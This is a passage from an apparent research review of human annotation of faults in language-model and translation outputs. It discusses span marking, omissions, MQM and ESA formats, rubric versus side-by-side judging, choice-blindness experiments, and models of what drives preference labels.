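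The faults found also depend on who is judging. In the earlier phase, two domain experts and a model developer described the problems in 68 answers. Of the 49 labels they used, only 20 were common to the experts and the developer. The developer paid more attention to how the system extracted information, while the experts cared more about scholarly quality and whether an answer would mislead a reader. The ten experts in the later phase also disagreed about what counts as a fault. Some wanted full technical detail, while others called the same amount verbose. Some liked it when the system admitted uncertainty, while others found this frustrating when they expected a definite answer. Showing these experts each other's marks wouldn't necessarily make them agree.

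*JuICE* tested ten language models as judges, and none found more than 48 percent of the errors that people had marked in its dataset. The models were worst at finding what the dataset calls cultural missingness, where a response leaves out context that a local reader would consider essential. The six best models found only 19 to 31 percent of these errors. They did better on grammar mistakes and checkable facts. In one story set in Indonesia, the scent of jasmine is a sign of peace, but many Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and spirits, a problem that fact-checking the individual words would not catch.

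A checklist can help models too, but the examples in it matter. When the researchers gave Google's Gemma 4 definitions and examples of every category, it found 39 percent of the errors instead of 34, but only 52 percent of its marks were correct, down from 60. When they gave it examples of only grammar mistakes and factual errors, it found fewer errors in four of the five subtler categories. An incomplete inventory might narrow human attention in the same way. Martin-Boyle and colleagues couldn't have seen this, because their experts commented freely before they saw the inventory.

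### Faults with no span

Some faults are omissions, so they aren't in any particular words. Suppose Answer A about pasta stopped after explaining that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains. Both of its sentences would be true, but the reader wouldn't learn whether the pasta takes longer to cook. A judge could highlight the last sentence because the answer should have continued there, the first because it wastes space, or nothing.

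Researchers have several ways to record such an omission, and each puts it in a different place.

- Attach it to nearby text. An Indonesian response in *JuICE* listed some of the country's minority religions but left out Catholicism and Confucianism, and the mark covers the list.
- Treat it as a fault in a true statement. Kasner and colleagues have a category called "misleading", which includes statements that are technically true but leave out important information.
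- Copy the missing item from the source. Annotators in *XQDT* (2026), who compare texts with structured data, copy any omitted fact from the data. This gives an exact record of what is missing, but only works when there is a source that lists what the text should contain.
- Mark the whole answer. Some experts in HaluQuestQA did this for incomplete answers. When Sachdeva and colleagues later trained a model to find incomplete sentences, they gave every sentence in such an answer the same label and explanation, so the model learned from many "incomplete" sentences that may have had nothing wrong with them.

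In all of these except the copied item, a map of the marks shows errors where the words may be fine. Researchers who study where faults occur should therefore separate omissions from errors in the text itself. Otherwise, marks on answers that stop too soon could cluster near the end and look like late errors.

The instructions can also keep omissions out of the record. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces the prompt for a model that compared clinical notes with transcripts in a working system. The prompt told the model that information missing from a note was not an error and must not be flagged, so the absence of flags does not show that a note was complete.

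Structural faults are hard to mark because they lie in how passages relate to each other. For redundant text, Dou and colleagues had workers mark both the first mention and the repetition, since neither would be redundant without the other. Contradictions are also hard to mark because a judge may not know which statement is false. Eight of the ten experts in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study complained of disjointed answers, such as ones that discussed each paper separately when the question was about how the papers connect. A judge could highlight the whole answer, but that is no more precise than a preference label.

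Problems with length and tone can also be hard to tie to one passage. An answer can be too long even if every sentence in it is useful, and cutting any one of several sentences would improve it. A condescending tone may come from a few words or from the whole answer. CH-Wang and colleagues let annotators mark a particular passage as "too wordy" or unsuitable in tone, but they also asked about each answer as a whole, partly to catch reasons that didn't belong to any highlight. An analysis that uses only the highlights will miss those reasons.

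### Training on marked spans

A training method that only penalises marked words can't supply what is missing. CH-Wang and colleagues instead had the model rewrite its answers, which can add material as well as remove it. They gave Llama an answer, all of one annotator's marks and reasons, and the source document. They asked it to fix one disliked passage at a time, changing the surrounding text if the fix required it, and to write out the full answer after each fix.

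An answer with three disliked passages becomes a chain of four versions. Each new version forms a preference pair with the one before it, and the newer version is the chosen response. The two are the same up to the first edited word, so in DPO the updates to that shared beginning cancel out. The training signal starts at the edit, although the text after it may still receive some of the credit or blame.

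According to the body of the paper, the rewriting went from left to right. But according to its appendix, the disliked passages were numbered randomly, and a prompt shown there tells the model to follow those numbers. The first fix may therefore not have been to the earliest fault in the answer.

The researchers trained several versions of Llama and had four people compare the models' answers to 40 new questions. They summarised the results as Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

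| Training data | Pairs | Elo | 95% interval for the gap to the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
| Finished rewrites only, as examples to imitate | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 |
| Annotators' choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| Original answer and first fix | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Original answer and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
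| Neighbouring versions, random sample | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
| Neighbouring versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 | top score |

Elo is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, where a gap of d points gives the stronger model a win probability of 1/(1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>). The top model leads the one trained on choices by 169 points, so people should prefer the top model's answer about 73 percent of the time. But the interval runs from 51 to 81 percent, so the true advantage could be negligible or very large. People made only 263 comparisons among the seven models, or about a dozen per pair. The differences between the top model and the three others trained on rewrites could easily be due to chance.

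An automatic judge based on GPT-4 made 2,898 comparisons and gave a similar ranking with narrower intervals. It rated the top model 253 points above the one trained on choices (interval 207 to 291). It also rated training on the first fix alone clearly below the best method, a difference the human comparisons couldn't establish.

The models trained on rewritten pairs started from a version of Llama already trained to imitate the finished rewrites, while the model trained on choices started from the original Llama. The extra training didn't improve the score by itself, as the first two rows of the table show, so it probably doesn't account for most of the gap. It could still have made the later preference training more effective. The researchers also tried several training methods for each kind of data and kept the one that did best on validation data, which was DPO for the annotators' choices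 and a variant called APO-down for the rewrites. When they used DPO on the step-by-step pairs, the model sometimes broke down completely.

The choices were also at a disadvantage because 277 preference labels is very few. Dutulescu and colleagues used about 209,000 pairs in their DPO experiment. CH-Wang and colleagues' result suggests that marks are worth collecting when there are few annotators, but it doesn't show that marks would still help a developer with a very large set of choices. The model also had only eight billion parameters, and the researchers say they don't know whether the method would improve a frontier model.

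With the same number of pairs, a random sample of fixes scored 95 points higher than the first fix alone, and the gap was even larger with the automatic judge. If the rewriting went from left to right, this might mean a model learns less from faults near the beginning than from faults throughout the text. But later fixes also start from an answer the model has already improved, so the pairs differ in more than the position of the fault.

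The experiment also lacks a version in which Llama rewrote its answers without seeing any marks, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the annotators' marks and how much from rewriting. Sachdeva and colleagues made a similar comparison for rewriting alone, without training on the results. An automatic error detector found errors in 23 percent of a set of Reddit answers. That fell to 10 percent when a model was simply asked to improve them, 6 percent when it was asked for a more complete and accurate answer, and 4 percent when a second model pointed out which sentences were incomplete and why. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require locating the fault, though locating it helped. On 51 answers from HaluQuestQA, by contrast, the simple request worked about as well as the experts' marks.

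CH-Wang and colleagues' rewrites would also suit a test of whether a marked passage caused a choice, because each pair of neighbouring versions is meant to differ mainly in one disliked passage. The researchers didn't run one, and they warn that some intermediate versions may be worse than the ones before them.

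## Comparing annotation formats: whole-text scores, marked errors and side-by-side views

What a judge marks depends partly on the annotation format. Researchers can measure this effect by giving judges the same texts in different formats. Most of these experiments come from machine translation, where professionals have marked errors for years and a source text helps judges decide what counts as an error. Judges agree much more in some formats, but often because the format narrows the task. Judges given a narrower task can miss the fault that would have decided their preference if they had chosen freely.

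### How marked errors become a score

In the standard format for translations, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics or MQM, a professional reads a translation next to its source and highlights each error. She gives each one a category, such as mistranslation, grammar or awkward style, and a severity. A major error significantly changes the meaning, while a minor error is noticeable but doesn't. She never gives an overall score, because a formula calculates it from her marks:

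$$\text{score} = -5 \times \text{major errors} - 1 \times \text{minor errors}$$

A translation with two major and three minor errors scores −13. Some versions add exceptions, such as a penalty of 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for a passage of gibberish.

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) points out two problems with this formula. It ignores length, so repeating the same text would change a score of −10 to −20 even though the translation was no worse. One mistake can also produce two marks. In one example, the German translation of "entered the burrata dimension" uses the verb for entering data. The right verb would also need a different auxiliary, so the annotator marked two errors for one wrong choice.

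### Two translations side by side

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared three formats on translated news. In the first, professional translators marked MQM errors in one translation at a time. In the second, they marked errors in two translations of the same passage side by side. In the third, they saw both translations and only picked the better one or called a tie. The same three people judged each translation in every format. To compare the formats, the researchers reduced every result to better, worse or tied and calculated Krippendorff's alpha.

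| | One at a time, errors marked | Side by side, errors marked | Side by side, choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

These figures are all low, partly because the researchers deliberately paired translation systems of similar quality. The one clear improvement, for English to German, required both the second translation and the marking. Song and colleagues suggest that judges who only choose between translations have to weigh accuracy, style and other qualities in their heads, which makes their decisions more variable.

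The side-by-side view had a larger effect on how consistently each person marked errors. If two translations share a wrong word, an annotator who marks it in one should mark it in the other. In Chinese-to-English translation, annotators did this for 27 percent of shared errors when they saw one translation at a time and 68 percent when they saw both. In English-to-German translation, the figure rose from 45 to 79 percent.

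Inconsistent marking can create a false preference. Suppose two equally good translations contain the same minor error and a judge marks it in only one. The marked translation scores −1 and the other scores 0, so she appears to prefer the unmarked one. The tie rates fit this explanation. When annotators marked one translation at a time, 7 percent of Chinese-to-English pairs tied, compared with 17 percent when they marked both side by side.

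The gain in consistency doesn't show that the marks are correct, and some of it is probably copying, since a judge who has highlighted a word on the left can easily find it on the right. But consistency also rose, from 27 to 47 percent, between Chinese-to-English translations that annotators hadn't seen next to each other. Song and colleagues think that comparing translations may have made annotators more alert to errors in general. However, they collected the one-at-a-time marks in 2023 and the others in 2024, so the annotators' extra experience could also explain some of the increase.

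The format also changed how annotators classified errors. In Chinese-to-English translation, they sometimes labeled an error as terminology or style when they saw one translation, but as accuracy when they saw two side by side. In the side-by-side view, they also marked many accuracy errors that they hadn't marked before.

The same people marked errors and made choices, so the study gives some idea of whether judges prefer the text with fewer marked errors. When judges marked two translations side by side, the marks and the choices gave the same result (better, worse or tied) for 63 percent of passage pairs, both for Chinese to English and for English to German. When they marked each translation separately, the match was 57 percent for Chinese to English and 54 percent for English to German. Judges made the marks and the choices on separate occasions, so some of the mismatch is noise. Still,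 marked errors leave many choices unexplained, even in translation, which has a detailed list of what counts as an error.

These differences mostly disappeared when the researchers averaged over many passages to rank systems. All three formats put the systems in each Chinese-to-English pair in the same order. For English to German, the choices reversed one of the five pairs, but the difference between those two systems wasn't significant in that format. A developer who only wants to know which system is better may therefore not need marks, but the averages don't show where the fault is in a particular text.

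Side-by-side marking may help less with long chatbot answers. In the longest third of the Chinese-to-English passages, which averaged 53 words, alpha was 0.17 for side-by-side marking and 0.20 for marking one at a time. For English to German, side-by-side marking still had the higher alpha in passages averaging 129 words, at 0.28 against 0.23.

In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) showed professional translators up to four English-to-Japanese translations on one screen. The translators marked errors and then scored each translation from 0 to 100. With three translations on screen instead of one, the time per passage fell from 78 to 54 seconds, and the average gap between two annotators' scores fell from 20 points to 17. With four, the gap rose to 19.

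However, annotators also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per passage with three translations compared with 1.9 with one. The time per marked error fell by only 13 percent, while the time per passage fell by 31 percent, so some of the time saved came from marking fewer errors. Every system also got a higher average score. Annotators may have overlooked errors because there was more to read, or stopped marking small faults once they saw that the other translations had them too. A translation's position on the screen made little difference to its score, and the quality of the translations beside it had a very small but consistent effect.

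### Marking errors before giving a score

Kocmi and colleagues proposed a simpler alternative to MQM called Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators mark major and minor errors without classifying them by type, then give the whole passage a score from 0 to 100. The score comes last so that annotators will take the highlighted errors into account when choosing it, which the researchers call priming.

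*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested for priming in judgments of model responses. One group of annotators checked responses for a list of errors and also rated overall quality, while another group rated only overall quality. The overall ratings from the group that checked for errors correlated more strongly with every type of error on the list.

Marking errors is useful if a developer wants judges to give them more weight. But it is a problem for anyone studying what decides an ordinary preference label, because marking changes the judgment it is supposed to explain. Priming may also have affected the choices in CH-Wang and colleagues' study, where annotators highlighted text before choosing.

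Even after priming, the overall score contains information that the marks don't. Kocmi and colleagues used an earlier professional MQM campaign as their standard and compared how different methods ranked 12 translation systems and a human translator. The overall ESA scores put 95 percent of the pairs of these 13 in the same order as the standard. Scores calculated from the ESA marks with the MQM formula did worse. They also did worse on individual passages, where one group of annotators' overall scores had a correlation of 0.23 with the standard and the scores calculated from their marks had 0.17.

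The attention checks in this study show that a fault can lower a score without being marked. The researchers replaced part of some translations with random words, so that a sentence about a postponed meeting ended in "squirrels tense". Each annotator saw both the intact and the damaged version. With ESA, annotators gave the damaged version a lower score 86 percent of the time, but highlighted the damage only 56 percent of the time. In at least 30 percent of cases, therefore, they gave a lower score without marking the nonsense. Chance may explain some of those lower scores, but probably not most.

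Under MQM, where only marked errors affect the score, annotators marked the damage 76 percent of the time. They were MQM professionals, so training may explain part of the difference from ESA. But ESA annotators also had less need to mark the damage because they could lower the score directly, so a passage they left unmarked may still have counted against the text.

The number of marks also depends heavily on who makes them. When judging the same translations, two groups using ESA marked an average of 0.45 and 1.00 errors per passage, and two groups of MQM professionals marked 0.53 and 3.37. Every group called about a third of its errors major. About 93 percent of one ESA group's marks overlapped with marks from the MQM group that marked more errors, but only 29 percent of that MQM group's marks overlapped with the ESA group's. Any shared character counted as an overlap, which is more likely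 when one group marks a lot of text. Even so, the groups seem to differ more in how much they mark than in what they consider wrong.

### A second pass over the marks

If judges leave errors unmarked because they overlooked them, a second review should find more errors. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) had professional translators review existing MQM marks. The marks came from the reviewer, another annotator or an automatic system, and reviewers didn't know which. They could keep, change or delete marks and add new ones. The figures below are for Chinese to English, as percentages of the number of existing marks.

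| Source of the marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer herself | 81% | 8% | 11% | 30% |
| Another annotator | 62% | 13% | 25% | 59% |
| An automatic system | 48% | 23% | 29% | 174% |

Reviewers added so many marks to the automatic ones because the automatic systems had found few errors. People had found 2.7 times as many on their first pass. The first row is more informative about human judges. When reviewing their own marks, they deleted about a tenth but added nearly a third as many new ones (41 percent for English to German), so their first pass had missed a lot that they themselves considered wrong.

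Judges are also inconsistent when they repeat an annotation task from scratch. Kocmi and colleagues asked MQM annotators to redo their annotations after two months, and only about 29 percent of the errors overlapped with those the same person had marked before. Some of the low overlap between judges therefore comes from each judge's own inconsistency.

Marks from different annotators matched better after review. For Chinese to English, the character-level F1 between two annotators rose from 0.31 to as much as 0.37 when both sets of marks had been reviewed. Riley and colleagues take this as a sign of better quality, because the two sets came from separate people. Some of the rise might instead come from the reviewed marks covering more text, which would increase overlap by chance.

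As with *JuICE*, reviewers may simply accept the marks they see. To test this, the researchers added false "major" errors to random words that no annotator had marked. Reviewers kept 13 percent of them unchanged in Chinese-to-English translation and 25 percent in English-to-German. One reviewer kept 79 percent.

### Judging every clause of a summary

Another way to stop judges from overlooking passages is to ask about each one. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tried this in *LONGEVAL* with summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, each about 200 words long. In one format, three judges rated how faithful the whole summary was to its source. In the other, the researchers split the summary into clauses, and three judges decided whether the source supported each one. The summary's score was the share of supported clauses.

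On a 100-point scale, the average standard deviation between judges fell from 18.5 to 6.8 points for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles. Both formats ranked the summarization systems in the same order.

Averaging alone would produce some of this improvement. Suppose a summary has 25 clauses, and judges' verdicts on each one have a standard deviation of 35 points. If the variations are independent, the average of all 25 has a standard deviation of only 35/√25, or 7 points, although no single verdict has become more reliable. A share of supported clauses also means the same thing to every judge, whereas two judges who think equally well of a summary may rate it 70 and 85. The comparison for the stories is weaker still because the whole-summary ratings came from an earlier study with different judges.

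Still, the clause format does seem to help people find errors. In a separate test, the researchers altered 50 clauses in human-written summaries by changing a name or adding a negation, and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Judges who were asked about each clause answered correctly 93 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The Scarecrow workers, who had to find errors for themselves, missed them much more often, but their texts and errors were different.

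Checking every clause is a lot of work, so Krishna and colleagues also calculated scores from a random half of the clauses. These scores ranked the summaries in nearly the same order as the full scores, with a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, but the spread between judges grew by 30 to 40 percent. They warn that sampling may work poorly for summaries with very few errors. If only one clause contains an error, a judge who gets a random half has an even chance of not being asked about it.

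### Why judges agree on preset units

In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) turned the evaluation of summaries into a checklist. They split a human-written reference summary into single facts, then asked crowd workers whether each fact appeared in a model's summary. Workers from the same pool also rated whole summaries from 1 to 5 in three other ways.

| What workers decided | Krippendorff's alpha |
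|---|---|
| Does this fact appear in the summary? | 0.75 |
| How good is the summary? (article not shown) | 0.35 |
| How similar is its content to the reference summary? | 0.27 |
| How well does it cover the article's important points? | 0.22 |

The first and third questions both ask about overlap with the reference summary, yet agreement is far higher on the first. A factual criterion is therefore not enough for high agreement, and the worker also needs a small, definite question.

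*BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark based on Brazilian university entrance exams, has similar results for model answers. Two people judged whether answers met 200 specific criteria, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.82. By contrast, agreement was negligible when CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators highlighted whatever they liked or disliked.

In free marking, each judge decides what to mark and where the mark starts and ends. Preset units settle those decisions in advance, so the judge only has to answer a question about a given piece of text.

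Preset units also avoid the ambiguity of an unmarked passage. If two judges of pasta Answer B had to answer "Is it true that the pasta will be done sooner?", neither could skip the claim, and both might say no.

A factual criterion helps because judges can check their answers against something other than their own reactions. If two people disagree about whether a fact appears in a summary, they can look again, and one of them will usually turn out to be wrong, whereas people who disagree about whether a hedge is considerate or annoying may both be describing their reactions correctly. The translation data partly support this distinction. Almaghout and colleagues report an F1 of 0.37 between human annotators for mistranslations but only 0.19 for awkward phrasing, although awkward phrasing was the second most common category. Agreement on grammar errors was no better, at 0.18, so clear rules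 don't guarantee that people will mark the same words.

Workers can agree closely when using a checklist even if people would disagree about how to write it. Liu and colleagues wrote all the facts themselves, and they acknowledge that other writers might have divided the summaries differently. Every worker got the same list, so those differences can't lower alpha. Judges can also agree perfectly on the listed facts and still miss the decisive fault if it isn't on the list.

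These studies change the unit and the criterion together, so they can't show exactly how much each contributes. A better test would give judges preset sentences and ask whether they like each one. If agreement stayed low, differences in taste would explain much of the disagreement over free marks. If it rose sharply, that disagreement would come more from how judges notice and select passages. Researchers who collect first-error labels also ask judges about preset units, in their case the steps of a solution.

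### Claims and rubrics for model responses

Shi and colleagues applied smaller units to ordinary preference labels. Their interface, DxHF, uses GPT-4 to split two responses into short claims that each contain one piece of information. It fades claims that seem less relevant to the question and draws links between similar claims across responses. The judge can still read the full text and still makes one overall choice.

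In an experiment with 160 crowd workers, choices matched the labels in Anthropic's dataset 66.3 percent of the time with the DxHF interface and 61.6 percent with a plain one. Each choice took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF. The gain in matches rose to 6.4 points when the researchers excluded people who were fully certain of their choices. The researchers call a match "accuracy", but the labels are themselves human preferences, so the result shows that judges came closer to other people's choices, not that they found more errors. The study used only ten pairs of responses, chosen to be similar in length and to require no specialist knowledge.

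An interface like this changes which parts of a response stand out. In the pasta example, it would probably link "longer" in Answer A with "sooner" in Answer B, making the contradiction easy to see even though both words come in the last sentence. A's opening hedge would become one claim among several, perhaps in faded text. These changes could help a judge catch the error, but they would also reduce the irritation an actual reader might feel at the start of the answer. Shi and colleagues say the interface isn't well suited to judging tone, style or coherence.

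Extra tools don't always increase agreement. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, let six trained annotators click on a word to highlight it everywhere in an article and its summaries. Average kappa for the choice of best summary fell from 0.59 to 0.46. But the highlighting may not have caused the drop, because the new interface also asked annotators to rank several top summaries instead of picking one, and they had used the old interface for six months. All six said the feature was useful, although one never used it and another highlighted 509 words.

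In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly compared scoring by preset criteria with free choice between answers. They recruited 51 practising lawyers to judge AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels of quality, using prompts that asked for more or less analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance. A lawyer either compared the three answers in pairs or scored them all against a rubric, a list of criteria that legal experts had written for the task.

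The comparisons matched the intended levels of quality better than the rubric scores did. Lawyers chose the answer intended to be better in 66.9 percent of comparisons, while that answer got the higher rubric score 54.2 percent of the time, with ties counted as half. Comparisons were also faster, with a median of 1.92 minutes each, against 4.73 minutes to score one answer with the rubric.

The gap looked much larger when the researchers pooled all the judgments for each task. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics. Each pair of levels had about 17 comparisons per task, and with that many, the majority is usually right even if each judgment is right only two times in three.

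The rubrics failed mostly because they didn't register the differences. When the researchers compared answers from different levels on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the results were ties. The prompts had varied qualities such as nuance and depth, which the rubrics may not have covered well. The result shows that a detailed list of yes-or-no questions can miss differences that experts notice when they read two answers together. Preset criteria aren't necessarily worse in general, since better rubrics might do better.

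The lawyers may often have noticed length, because the higher-level answers tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated some of the lower-level answers to make them the longer ones, and lawyers judged 300 of these reversed pairs. They estimate that length accounted for about 66 percent of the original advantage over chance, assuming that extra length helps a better answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Applying that estimate to the overall figure of 66.9 percent would leave an advantage of about 6 points over chance, not much more than the rubrics' 4. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a longer answer can also meet more rubric criteria. Length may also be part of the quality the lawyers were looking for, because a legal answer that covers exceptions and unusual cases usually needs more space.

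## Testing the reasons judges give for a choice

Every annotation format depends on judges to report what is wrong, but a judge can sincerely report one fault when she chose for another reason. Researchers have tested stated reasons by tricking people into explaining choices they didn't make. They have also looked for patterns across thousands of choices, which can reveal influences that no judge mentions. Both methods suggest that stated reasons contain some information about a choice, but that even a specific, confident reason can be wrong.

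### Explaining a choice after a secret swap

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 crowd workers each compare 20 pairs of short responses from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data. After ten of these choices, Wu showed the worker a single response on a new page, without an A or B label, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the worker to explain why. In four of the ten cases, the response shown was the one the worker had rejected.

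Workers pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 trials, so 91 percent of the swaps went undetected. The 95 percent confidence interval is 86 to 94 percent, but that calculation assumes the trials were independent. The 18 detections came from 11 people, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Wu then had language models sort the 200 justifications by which response they described.

| What the justification described | Share | Example |
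|---|---|---|
| The response the worker had chosen | 34.5% | Praise for details about Columbus's plans that were not on the screen |
| Neither response in particular | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |
| The swapped-in response | 21.0% | Praise for a list of steps that only the rejected response contained |
| The swap itself | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |

For a prompt about why people call Lucifer the "morning star", one worker chose a response about the planet Venus, which shines brightly in the morning sky and which people may have associated with the Devil. The justification page instead showed the rejected response. It described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun, but did not explain the origin of the name. The worker praised this response as "specific and accurate" and cited the statement about brightness.

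The worker can't have chosen the first response because of that statement, since the response doesn't contain it. If the worker had highlighted a passage instead of writing a sentence, the highlight would have recorded a strength in a response the worker had just rejected. The justification contains no sign of this. In general, justifications from undetected swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write.

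But judges' justifications make them look more reliable than the 91 percent figure does. More justifications described the original response than the swapped one, although only the swapped one was on the screen. Those workers had remembered something about the response they chose, even if that detail hadn't decided their choice.

The shares are also somewhat uncertain. After a manual check of the sorting, three more models re-examined only the justifications that seemed to describe the swapped response, and reclassified 13 of them. Because the models didn't re-examine the other categories, this step could only make that category smaller. The sorting also covered only swapped trials, so it is unclear whether judges write generic reasons less often when there is no swap.

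### Did people really fail to notice?

The method comes from psychology. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked 120 people which of two photographed faces was more attractive. The researchers sometimes used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked people why they had chosen it. People noticed immediately in only 13 percent of 354 swaps, and in no more than 26 percent by a generous count that included later interviews. When they missed the swap, they explained the choice they hadn't made with as much detail, emotion and confidence as their real choices. The researchers called this choice blindness.

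In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. Philosophers still dispute what this shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics misinterpret the result because they misidentify what introspection is about.

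Another of the 1977 experiments is closer to marking spans. Students read an extract from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, but 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Readers who hadn't seen it predicted much the same effect. People may therefore point to a passage because it seems like the kind that would matter, whether or not it mattered to them.

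People in choice-blindness experiments may also notice more than they admit. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 64 people choose between pictures while an eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened more when the computer showed the picture the person hadn't chosen, whether or not the person said anything. People also said afterwards that they had noticed swaps they hadn't mentioned. The effect depended heavily on how easy the pictures were to tell apart. The first experiment made swaps easier to notice than the card trick did, because it showed each picture for five seconds before asking for a reason and included eight swaps per person instead of three.

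Wu found nine similar cases, in which workers never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that the distinction between failing to notice and keeping quiet makes no difference to developers, because an annotation platform records the same data either way. But it does affect how far anyone should trust stated reasons. A worker who notices the swap and politely plays along may know why she made her real choice, and she could say so in ordinary annotation, where the software shows her the response she actually chose.

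### How far the result applies to ordinary annotation

Wu's workers could not notice a swap or check their reasons against the text, but judges using professional interfaces might be able to, because these often keep both responses on the screen. Wu's workers were also a small group of crowd workers, and trained annotators might behave differently.

The workers wrote their reasons after choosing, so they could only defend a decision they had already made. They were also asked what was good about the chosen response, not what was wrong with the other one. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about the faults judges name. A judge who rejected a response because of one glaring error might remember that error better than the winner's merits.

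Wu suggests that the preference labels may be unstable, but the experiment doesn't test this, because the software had recorded each choice before the swap. To test it, researchers would have to show people the same pairs again and see whether they made the same choices. Many of the pairs may have been close, since the workers' choices matched the existing labels only 56 percent of the time, and judges may accept a swap more easily when they had little preference.

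### Marking faults before choosing

Having judges mark responses before choosing between them, as in CH-Wang and colleagues' study, avoids part of the problem, but a judge's overall impression can still affect what she marks. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* tested this by sometimes showing crowd workers a response that the model had written for a different prompt. Workers correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although being off topic doesn't make a response either of these. This happened even though the instructions told workers to judge each type of error separately and they marked errors before giving an overall score.

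The priming results for overall scores suggest that marking faults can also change the choice. Developers could measure this by giving the same pairs to two groups of judges, one that marks faults before choosing and one that only chooses.

It's even harder to say which fault decided a choice if the judge had no preference until someone asked for one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is common in RLHF data. They draw on decades of survey research to separate several kinds of answer:

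- Genuine preferences stay fairly stable over time and across different wordings of the question.
- Constructed preferences are ones that people assemble on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.
- Non-attitudes are answers that people give without having any preference.
- Measurement artifacts come from the task itself, for instance when one judge takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

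In one analysis, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. Some close verdicts would change whichever annotators were left out, so the reversals don't mean that those verdicts were all meaningless.

If a judge constructs her preference while she reads, the fault that decides it may depend on her instructions. She might reject one response for a wrong figure when told to look for factual errors, but reject the other for its tone when told to imagine being the user. In each case, the reason could accurately explain her choice. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that judges probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and they worry mainly about ambiguous or value-laden questions. Judges' stated reasons are probably also more reliable in the clear cases.

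### Inferring reasons from many choices

Researchers can set explanations aside and look for properties of responses that predict what people choose. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, did this with 5,240 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two chatbots' answers. They compared the responses in each pair on 29 properties, such as length, friendliness, admitting limits and freedom from errors. GPT-4-Turbo supplied nearly all the ratings. The researchers then estimated a weight for each property:

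$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i} \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here φ<sub>i</sub> is 1 if A has more of property i, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight α<sub>i</sub> is positive if people like the property and negative if they dislike it. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in reward split into contributions from named properties.

With everything else equal, a response with fewer severe errors than the other had a 63 percent chance of winning. Having fewer moderate errors raised the chance to only 52 percent, and having fewer minor errors left it at 49 percent. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the same pairs, the figures were 76, 58 and 50 percent.

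Users may have missed the errors, or noticed them and not cared. The comparison also favours GPT-4-Turbo, because it had also identified the errors. Its choices could hardly reflect errors it had overlooked, and when it flagged errors that weren't there, users looked careless for ignoring them. Four of the researchers checked a sample of the errors it flagged and agreed with 85 percent of them.

However, the finding doesn't depend entirely on GPT-4-Turbo. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, where crowd workers marked the errors, refusing a reasonable request lowered overall ratings most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt had much smaller effects.

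Chatbot Arena users also clearly disliked responses that admitted their limits, especially when the request was unsafe. Such an admission often comes with a refusal, so users may have minded not getting an answer more than the admission itself.

Li and colleagues had to choose their properties in advance, but in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found them automatically in seven datasets. For each pair of responses, they converted both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the responses' content, and subtracted one from the other. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct its input from a few active features. It had 32 features for each dataset, about four of which were active for a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers estimated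 how each feature affected a response's chance of winning when length was held constant.

These features improved on random guessing about two-thirds as much as a reward model did when predicting choices. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. In Anthropic's data, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the chance of winning by 14 points.

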